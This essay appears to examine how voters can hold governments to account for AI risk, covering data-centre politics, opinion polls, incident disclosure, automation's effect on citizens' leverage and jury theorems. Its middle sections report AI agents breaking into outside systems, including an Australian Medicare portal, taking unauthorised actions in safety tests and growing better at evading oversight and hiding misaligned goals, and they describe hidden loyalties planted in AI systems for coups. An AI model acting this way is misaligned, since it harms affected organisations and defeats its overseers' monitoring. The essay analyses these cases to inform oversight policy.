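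Exit polls can give a different impression. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes an NBC News poll in which 23% of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But voters can call an issue major without changing their vote because of it, and they were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial one.

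Ballot measures are better evidence because they put a single question to voters. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed having data centres in their community, including 52% of Republicans. Opponents preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still associated with Democratic voting after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This does not establish that data centres won votes for Democrats, because some people may have turned against President Trump for other reasons and then against the data centres he supported.

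Politicians acted before the results were in. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new data centre permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system that was issuing them, but Abbott still lost. As in Besley and Burgess's model, an official who feared losing votes acted on a visible problem, and publicity exposed that the state was not keeping his promise.

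Most people objected to the buildings themselves. Asked to explain their views, 28% of respondents in the August survey mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Nazzaro and Frazin note that data centres are among the few tangible signs of AI development. Stopping construction might slow that development, but it would not make existing models safer. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US data centre expansion.

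### What people tell pollsters

People also worry about harms they have not experienced. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Around three quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

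Survey respondents can call human control important without having to give anything up for it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults and shows how their wishes can conflict. Most wanted AI development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A politician could cite the same survey to justify strict limits or hardly any. Respondents were clearer about who should be in charge. They generally did not trust AI companies to manage AI responsibly on their own, and more of them wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

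The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. So voters can fear a catastrophe they haven't lived through, but they seem to lack a way to tell which politicians would prevent it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

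### Who knew about the incidents, and when

Anyone walking through Calcutta in 1943 could see that people were starving, but when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, nobody outside the company seems to have noticed for almost three months. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the break-in from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

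Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

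The public found out on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregate statistics rather than patients' records, and that Albanese promised to investigate why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

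For the first eight weeks, the only evidence of the breach was in computer records that nobody had examined. OpenAI then knew about the breach for four weeks before Australia did. During those four weeks, an Australian newspaper could have reported it only if someone inside the company had told the paper. Australians can punish their own government for poor security or weak laws, but they have no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI. Publicity still had some effect. According to Information Age, the incident has given the Australian government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

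Anthropic also took months to find one of its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the search missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for the nonprofit evaluator METR, the company found a fourth case, which dated from January. It then checked roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The public learned of the January incident on 9 September.

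A company that reports an incident also gets the first chance to explain it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of this kind were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company blames a security failure and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The difference matters to lawmakers because fixing a network setting would not fix either problem in the models.

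Voters also have to rely on other people's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of Anthropic's report for their October METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. They also rated Anthropic's monitoring as weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version.

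In late October, Anthropic filed documents with the US securities regulator before a planned sale of shares. In them, the company warned investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

### A catastrophe without precedent

Indian voters have seen many droughts and can compare one government's relief with another's. Nobody has lived through a loss of control over a very capable AI system, so voters have no past government responses to compare.

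Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year under a careful government and 2% under a careless one. Voters start out thinking that their government is equally likely to be either. After four years without a catastrophe, which has a probability of 96% under the careful government and 92% under the careless one, they should put the chance that theirs is careful at

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.92) = 51%

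Voters learn almost nothing about whether a government is careless with AI from four years without a catastrophe, even if a careless government runs twice the risk of a careful one. They would learn more from a catastrophe, but perhaps too late to vote on it. A government that spends money on prevention therefore gets little credit for it, much as American presidents got no detectable credit from voters for disaster preparedness.

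Smaller incidents happen more often, so voters can learn more from them. Suppose serious but limited incidents happen independently and average two in a four-year term under the careful government and six under the careless one. The chance of exactly two is about 27% under the careful government and 4.5% under the careless one. Voters who thought the two kinds of government equally likely, and then saw two incidents, should be 86% confident that theirs is careful.

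But voters can learn this only if they hear about every incident. If the careless government let companies conceal two thirds of their incidents, voters would expect to hear of two under either government and could not use the number to tell the governments apart. A company may also report more incidents because it has searched harder. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because it checked more transcripts, not because its models had started to behave worse.

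### Supplying the missing conditions

Warning incidents make a hidden danger visible and can help people find remedies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in such tests, and has since changed that practice. It published the incident itself on 4 August, so the public did not have to wait for Anthropic to disclose it.

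However, small failures may not prepare anyone for a large one. Cutting off internet access contains a model that has no other way out, but may not stop one that can persuade a staff member to help it. Anthropic also warned in its filing that more capable models have become better at evading oversight, including by concealing misaligned goals. If so, visible incidents could become rarer as the danger grew, and voters might conclude that AI was becoming safer.

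Mandatory reporting makes it harder for companies to keep known incidents secret and gives governments more time to act. WilmerHale notes that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and that New York and Illinois have copied it. According to the National Law Review, House Democrats have gone further and asked five companies to tell Congress about incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, though this is a request, not a law.

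A 48-hour rule would have produced a report of the Medicare breach by 14 August at the latest, almost four weeks before OpenAI's email. It would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the breach. A report to Congress might not have reached the Australian government, so a useful rule would also have to require companies to tell whoever was affected. A rule covering only incidents that kill or injure people would not have applied to this breach.

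Outside evaluators can find what a company has missed or understated and test whether its remedies work. METR's request for transcripts led to the discovery of the January incident, and its October review showed that the public evidence was too flattering. How much the public learns depends on the terms of the review. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut parts of it, though it did neither. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose that it had done so.

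In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. The public could learn roughly what METR concluded but could not check all of its evidence.

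There are also few evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. The security specialist Jacob Krell, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said six people could not audit a leading AI company and would leave many records unread. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both reactions are reasonable, since six people can find serious problems but cannot rule out others.

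Whistleblowers can reveal things that a company has not reported and evaluators have not asked about, such as managers ignoring a warning before any incident has happened. They can also say who was responsible, which helps voters and lawmakers decide whom to blame. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote publicly that colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Democrats responded by loudly demanding regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* The blogger thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned too and said the companies were not being nearly careful enough.

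These two spoke out as they left their jobs. A resignation shows that an informed person is worried, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the worry is justified. Legal protection would help most if it let employees give documents to a regulator without losing their jobs or breaking confidentiality agreements. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but a researcher in another country may have no such protection.

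None of these measures is a proven remedy for loss of control, and none gives a government time to act if the first serious failure cannot be reversed. In that case, the government would have to act before the harm. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group secureainow, argues that the United States did this with nuclear power by creating an independent regulator before any reactor had melted down. But the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation only in 1975, after partial meltdowns in Idaho in 1955 and near Detroit in 1966. Before that, the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted reactors. The danger also had a precedent, because people had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima.

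If companies needed official approval to release their most powerful models, the government would share responsibility for each release, which is another condition that is now missing. Voters still could not observe the risk directly, but an evaluator or whistleblower could tell them whether officials had enforced the rules. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that makes testing and approval mandatory, though it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Even that would leave a gap, since a model can cause harm before its release. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

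## What gives citizens leverage and what automation does to it

Voters can punish a government only if it leaves office when it loses. Governments usually do, partly because one that ignored an election would face resistance. Workers could strike, taxpayers could stop paying, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. Citizens' leverage is this ability to hurt rulers by withholding work, taxes, military service or obedience. It may also explain why elites extended the vote to them, even though doing so gave away some of the elites' own power.

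### A promise that nobody believes

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. The elites could have given poor people money instead, but in their model, people can revolt only in some years, and the elite has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Poor people know this, so they don't believe promises of future payments. Extending the vote makes redistribution last, because a poor majority can then set taxes every year, including years when it could not revolt.

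For example, suppose the payments are worth 10 a year to a poor person, who counts each year's income as worth 10% less than the year before's. Payments every year from now on are then worth 100 today. A revolt is worth 60, because it destroys some of the wealth it seizes. If the elite pays now, and afterwards only in the share *q* of years when people could revolt, its promise is worth

10 + 90*q*

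If people could revolt in one year out of five, the promise is worth 28, so they will revolt now unless they get the vote. If they could revolt in four years out of five, it is worth 82, and the elite can pay them off and keep power. Poor people who are always well organised may therefore be less likely to win the vote than those who can threaten revolt only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced welfare programmes early but had a parliament that could not appoint ministers.

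Plenty of evidence shows that politicians talked about revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, and Sweden's Conservatives accepted reform in 1918 amid mass protests, soon after revolutions in Russia and Germany. But a politician who wants a reform passed has a reason to exaggerate the danger of refusing it, and historians disagree about how close Britain came to revolution.

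Grey's 1832 reform also fits the model badly. It raised the share of men who could vote from about 12% to 17%, but in the model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority has no value as a promise because they still can't set taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson say adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reforms like this one.

The threat of revolution is hard to measure because a timely concession prevents the revolt. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a measure, reasoning that these inspire people at home and frighten their rulers. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform. Such an increase in the odds would raise a 4% chance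 of reform in a given year to about 7%.

Revolutions may spread democratic ideas as well as fear, so some of this effect could come from persuasion. Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured influences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. Adam Przeworski's worldwide study, *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), also finds that poorer classes gained the vote by fighting for it. Women, by contrast, seem to have gained it mostly because of electoral considerations.

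Daniel Treisman reaches a different conclusion in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), which examines every democratisation since 1800. Theories in which rulers choose to share power, from fear or for other reasons, fit at most about a third of cases. In more than two thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. Treisman counts transitions to democracy rather than extensions of the vote, which partly explains the difference.

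Even a ruler's mistake helps people only if somebody can take advantage of it. Augusto Pinochet, Chile's dictator, held a plebiscite in 1988 that he expected to win. When he lost, the other military commanders refused to help him override the result.

### When part of the elite wants reform

Some elites may have extended the vote to get better government for themselves. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, start from the patronage of early nineteenth-century British politics, in which politicians spent public money on favours for voters who might switch sides, and other members of the elite got little.

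In a simple example, a government has 100 to spend and there are 100 voters, 40 of whom might switch sides. It can give each of the 40 a favour worth 2.5, or build a water system worth 1.5 to everyone. The favours win over more of the 40, so the other 60 voters get nothing. If the vote is extended to 1,000 people, 400 of whom might switch, each favour shrinks to 0.25. The water system is still worth 1.5 to everyone, so it becomes the better way to win votes. The 60 neglected voters gain from this reform and are a majority of the original electorate, so they would vote for it even if the poor posed no threat.

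Cholera and fast-growing cities made clean water more valuable to both rich and poor. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years. Between 1790 and 1890, local government's share of public spending rose from 17% to 41%, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell after the 1832 reform, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that extending the vote was a promise to redistribute.

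Acemoglu and Robinson point out that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, but a world war had raised taxes in between. Wider voting often slowed spending on sanitation in individual towns, which also counts against Lizzeri and Persico's explanation. They present their explanation as a complement to the threat of revolution, and both probably contributed.

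Their argument matters for AI because it applies even when people without the vote have no leverage. It depends on some of the powerful sharing a problem with everyone else, as rich Londoners did when epidemics spread from the East End to the West End. Loss of control over AI would also threaten its owners, so some of them might welcome wider oversight for their own protection, though this threat would give them no reason to share their income.

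### Soldiers and taxpayers

Rulers have also needed people to fight and to pay for wars. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* describes theories in which elites extend the vote because they cannot finance some valuable project alone, and people will contribute more if they gain a say in how the money is spent. Conscription is a similar exchange, in which people provide their labour, and perhaps their lives, instead of money.

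Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the argument about armies with data going back to the Napoleonic Wars. They left out countries where all men could already vote. In the remaining cases, the estimated chance that a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year was:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
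| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Conscription made a clear difference to voting rights only when conscripts were fighting. It did not predict votes for women, whom these states hardly ever conscripted. It also did not predict transitions to democracy after wars, as it should have if rulers mainly feared armed men coming home. Ingesson and colleagues conclude that governments were extending the vote to compensate soldiers for their service. Canada did so openly in 1917, when it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

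The analysis rests on just 47 extensions of the vote, only some of which happened during wars. Some cases are also debatable. Ingesson and colleagues count Germany's grant of the vote to men over 25 in 1871 as an example of the bargain, but Acemoglu and Robinson say that landlords controlled rural voting and an oligarchy still governed. A government may therefore reward its soldiers with a vote that gives them little power.

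### What a strike is worth

A general strike is the simplest example of citizens' leverage. Suppose a country produces 100 a year and its people threaten to strike unless they get 20. If a strike would cost the rulers 60, they do better to concede. If machines then take over most of the work and the same strike would cost only 6, the rulers refuse, though they might still pay up to 6 to avoid it.

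Rulers in this example keep conceding until the cost of a strike falls below 20. Automation could therefore continue for years without visibly changing how rulers treat people, and then a little more of it could end the concession. People could not predict this from how well they live now.

People can lose leverage without becoming poorer. If automation also made the economy ten times larger, a strike costing 6% of output would cost the equivalent of 60% of the original output. People could then extract up to three times as much as before, even though their share had fallen. But their gains would depend on output continuing to grow faster than their share shrank.

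Automation can also make repression cheaper. In Aidt and Jensen's model, an elite extends the vote if that costs less than crushing a revolt. Suppose sharing power would cost the elite 2 a year, or 20 in total when it counts later years for less, as in the earlier example. If crushing a revolt costs 30, the elite shares power. If better surveillance cuts that cost to 5, the elite crushes the revolt, even if the people are as angry and well organised as before.

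### Votes won without a threat

This makes it harder to tell what the vote itself achieves. In many of the best-known cases, people gained the vote because they already had leverage, and they kept that leverage afterwards. British workers could strike both before and after 1867, so their better treatment in later decades may have come from strikes as much as from votes. If so, those cases may be weak evidence of what a vote would do for people whose work nobody needed.

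Reforms that did not come from a threat are a better test of whether voting matters in its own right, and Brazil's voting machines are the best example. The government did not introduce them because illiterate people were threatening revolt. Once the machines were in use, illiterate people's votes began to count and health spending rose. Poor people in the places that got the machines first were no better able to strike than poor people elsewhere, so the vote itself must have made the difference.

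Women's suffrage in the United States supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Acemoglu and Robinson think British women won the vote more because social values changed than because of any threat, and the same was probably true in much of the United States. American public health spending still rose once women could vote, at least for a while.

These cases show that a group can gain from the vote without much leverage of its own, but not that elections would work if nobody had leverage. Brazilian politicians cared about illiterate people's votes because they expected the winner of the election to take office. They expected this because soldiers, officials, judges and taxpayers would probably not have accepted anyone else. A group without leverage can rely on other people to uphold elections only if those people have leverage themselves, which they would not if the entire population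 had lost it.

### States that no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could bring about this situation without anyone planning it. In its view, governments and markets serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work. For example, workers have received around 60% of American national output for over a century, so companies have had to sell mainly to people who earn wages.

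Each step away from this dependence could be reasonable on its own. A company replaces staff because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its army because a rival state might. Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, so the government has less to gain from educated and healthy citizens. Officials and police officers who might have refused an unjust order leave and are not replaced. Companies that have grown rich from AI then use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which makes all of this harder to reverse. Elections might continue throughout, with politicians relying on AI systems to write the laws and carry them out.

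Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain well off but have little influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

The argument assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. Partial automation might increase some workers' leverage, because a strike by the few technicians who keep an automated port running could close it. The technicians could use that leverage to defend their own pay, but would have no particular reason to defend other people's.

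Drago and Laine (2025) focus on incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*, warning in the introduction that automating all work would remove the economy's need for "regular people". In an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine raises a concern wider than the gap between rich and poor. When factories and data centres matter more to production than people do, society as a whole has less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power become harder to displace.

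The strength of these arguments depends on how much of past progress came from leverage. Von Knebel (2026, in *Tearing at the Seams?*) reviewed theories of why democracy arose and lasted, and asked which of the causes they propose would survive automation. Most seem likely to weaken. Governments would need fewer soldiers and educated workers, and if a few owners held most of the wealth, they would have more to lose from redistribution. AI might also let autocrats run an economy from the centre, which Soviet planners could not do because they could not process enough information.

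Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, because countries where more people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of leverage, since people can strike without guns. Aidt and Jensen's evidence on revolutions abroad is more direct evidence of what rulers feared. As von Knebel acknowledges, modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases, and the causes are hard to separate.

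### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine named their series after the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals are often badly governed. A government funded by oil revenue needs little from its citizens, so it can neglect them or buy their loyalty. In an early version of the essay, Drago compares human-level AI to coal and oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine, because only very rich organisations could develop it and a few of them would control it.

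The evidence for the resource curse is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, a resource harms democracy when the income from it goes straight to the government. Whether AI has the same effect could then depend on who collects the profits.

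Norway is the usual counterexample. It discovered large oil reserves in 1969, saved much of the money in a public fund, and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norwegian men had won universal suffrage in 1898 and women in 1913, so strong institutions were in place long before the oil. Norwegians also still work, and taxes on the rest of the economy pay for most public spending. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but not that it can survive when its people have no labor or taxes to withhold.

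The Gulf monarchies are closer to that condition. Their citizens have little power to remove their rulers but receive good public services, and von Knebel suggests that automated autocracies might also provide good services to stay popular. Migrants make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work, but they have no vote and receive far less than citizens. They have little leverage because employers can replace them and the government can deport them. Doing necessary work protects people only if they are hard to replace, and advanced AI could make almost everyone replaceable.

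### Soldiers who can refuse

Power could also change hands quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this. Today even dictators rely on other people to fight for them and run the government, but an AI workforce could remove that need.

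AI could help a few people seize power in three ways. A leader could openly build AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could secretly give a system a hidden loyalty. For example, an army might buy drones that appear to obey its commanders but would actually obey whoever had tampered with them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military networks.

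How much protection automation would remove depends on how often soldiers refuse to take part in coups. When French generals in Algeria rebelled against Charles de Gaulle in 1961, conscripts helped defeat them by disobeying their officers. But conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973, and Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that countries with conscript armies had fewer coups. So ordinary soldiers are a less reliable safeguard than the argument might suggest. Still, every coup in those data required some people's cooperation, so the data cannot show what would happen if automation made that cooperation unnecessary.

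AI systems could in principle be better than soldiers at refusing to help with a coup, if developers trained them never to help with one. Unlike a conscript's reluctance to shoot his neighbours, that refusal would depend on the developers' honesty, so it would protect people only if outsiders could check that the training had worked and that nobody could quietly undo it.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

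Governments already use AI to control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest across China with government contracts for facial-recognition software, and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest in their area.

Weather affects whether people protest but has nothing to do with local politics, so researchers used it to test whether the facial recognition software worked. In places that had bought more of the software, weather that normally brought people onto the streets produced less unrest. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, including commercial products, and were more likely to export. Spending on repression thus helped fund better AI, which could make later repression cheaper.

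The weather makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. However, a city that buys facial recognition may also police protests more harshly in other ways, which could explain some of the fall in unrest. The study supports the claim that AI can make repression easier, but because police officers still had to act on what the software found, it doesn't test whether a government could do without them.

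### What could replace lost leverage

Pensioners are an encouraging case because they have political power even though few employers need their work. British governments have promised since 2011 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Pensioners could not have won this by striking, but they vote in large numbers. But their votes, like those of illiterate Brazilians, matter because other people uphold the elections. Younger workers also have reasons to support pensions, since they have parents and expect to grow old, whereas the owners of an automated economy might never expect to need an income from the state.

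Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back, because political parties form around it and make it hard to exclude people again. But this protection can fail. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and lost its republic to a coup the following year. Research cited by von Knebel finds that only about one in five democracies avoids a complete breakdown once it begins to slide towards autocracy.

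In the general strike example, automation has reduced the rulers' loss from a strike to 6, and they would save 20 by cancelling elections and ending the concession. If resistance from judges, officials and rival politicians added a loss of 15, the rulers would lose 21 by cancelling elections and would leave them alone. But if AI systems replaced many of those officials and reduced the added loss to 10, the total would fall to 16 and the elections would be in danger. On this reasoning, keeping people in courts, armies and ministries could protect democracy even where machines would do the work better. People would also find it easier to win rules requiring this now, while their work still gives them bargaining power.

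AI could also help citizens organise. It could translate between groups that share no language, explain a long bill to the people it would affect, or find people who share a complaint. That would make a strike or a campaign easier to start, but it would not increase the pressure a strike puts on a government that no longer needs the workers. AI of this kind therefore helps most while elections and courts still function.

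Von Knebel raises the possibility that autonomous weapons will spread beyond governments within two decades. Rulers might then have reason to fear their people again and to offer them a share of power. But if citizens could afford weapons that threaten a government, so could criminals and terrorists, who could use them against everyone else.

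## When more decision-makers help and when they add risk

Wider participation might also lead to better decisions because more people contribute their judgement. Even a government with nothing to fear from its people could learn from them. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved that, under certain conditions, a majority of many voters is more likely to be right than any one of them. His jury theorem applies to people who decide together. When each person can act alone, as anyone with their own copy of a powerful AI model could, adding people can make a disastrous mistake more likely.

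### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake says nothing about whether another voter is mistaken. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Larger groups move further from the individual figure:

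| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

The majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right if voters are even slightly better than a coin toss, and almost certain to be wrong if they are slightly worse.

The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. The question of whether a model can help someone build a weapon has one, but the question of how much risk people should accept in return for cheaper medicine may not.

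### When voters share a mistake

Voters' errors are rarely independent, even in a secret ballot, because people rely on the same news and evidence. Suppose the evidence on some question is sound three times out of four, and each voter is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is now right only about 75% of the time, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. A majority of a million does no better than that, or than a majority of eleven independent voters, because most voters go wrong together whenever the evidence misleads them.

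According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, as a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way. Larger groups can still do better than small ones, but only up to this limit. Condorcet's conclusion that a very large group is almost certain to be right would require voters to be independent and to be right more often than not whatever evidence they share, and these two conditions almost never hold together.

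A public vote on whether an AI model was safe would face this problem if everyone relied on the developer's own safety report. METR found that the public evidence on Anthropic's monitoring was too flattering. Adding a million voters who relied on that evidence would not have corrected the impression, but a second evaluator with separate evidence might have.

### Landemore's case for inclusion

In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes an argument that depends less on numbers. She attributes a group's intelligence to its members' ability and to their cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how they see a problem, look for solutions and predict results. Including more people tends to increase this diversity, which Landemore thinks helps both when people discuss possible solutions and when they vote on them.

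Her example of discussion is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts lead the other eleven to re-examine the evidence and change their votes. A screenwriter can make sure the dissenter is right, but in a real jury room the same process might talk eleven people out of a correct verdict.

Diversity helps with voting and forecasting because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose two people forecast a cost that turns out to be 100. One says 80 and the other says 110, so their average, 95, is closer than either forecast. But more diversity is not always better. If the second person had said 140, the average would have been 110, and the group's error would have doubled from 5 to 10. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that ability and diversity do not have equal roles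 in the mathematics.

For problem-solving, Landemore relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they concluded that a team picked at random from a large pool of intelligent problem solvers can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike. Romaniega gives a small example that satisfies the theorem's conditions. Three solvers are looking for the best of four positions, and each moves as follows:

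| Starting position | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 across the four starting positions, and solvers 2 and 3 each average about 0.69. A team of copies of solver 1 also scores 0.75, because every copy gets stuck at B. Solvers 2 and 3 are each worse than solver 1, but they score 0.81 when they take turns. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach D.

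Solver 3, however, adds nothing to solver 1, because solver 1 can improve every position that solver 3 can. A new member helps only if it can do something the others can't, and that is a kind of ability, so being different is not enough.

### Thompson's criticism

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem shows very little. It assumes that no solver can always find the best answer alone and, once corrected for a missing condition, that all of them together always can. Its conclusion, that the whole collection beats copies of its best member, follows almost directly from these assumptions.

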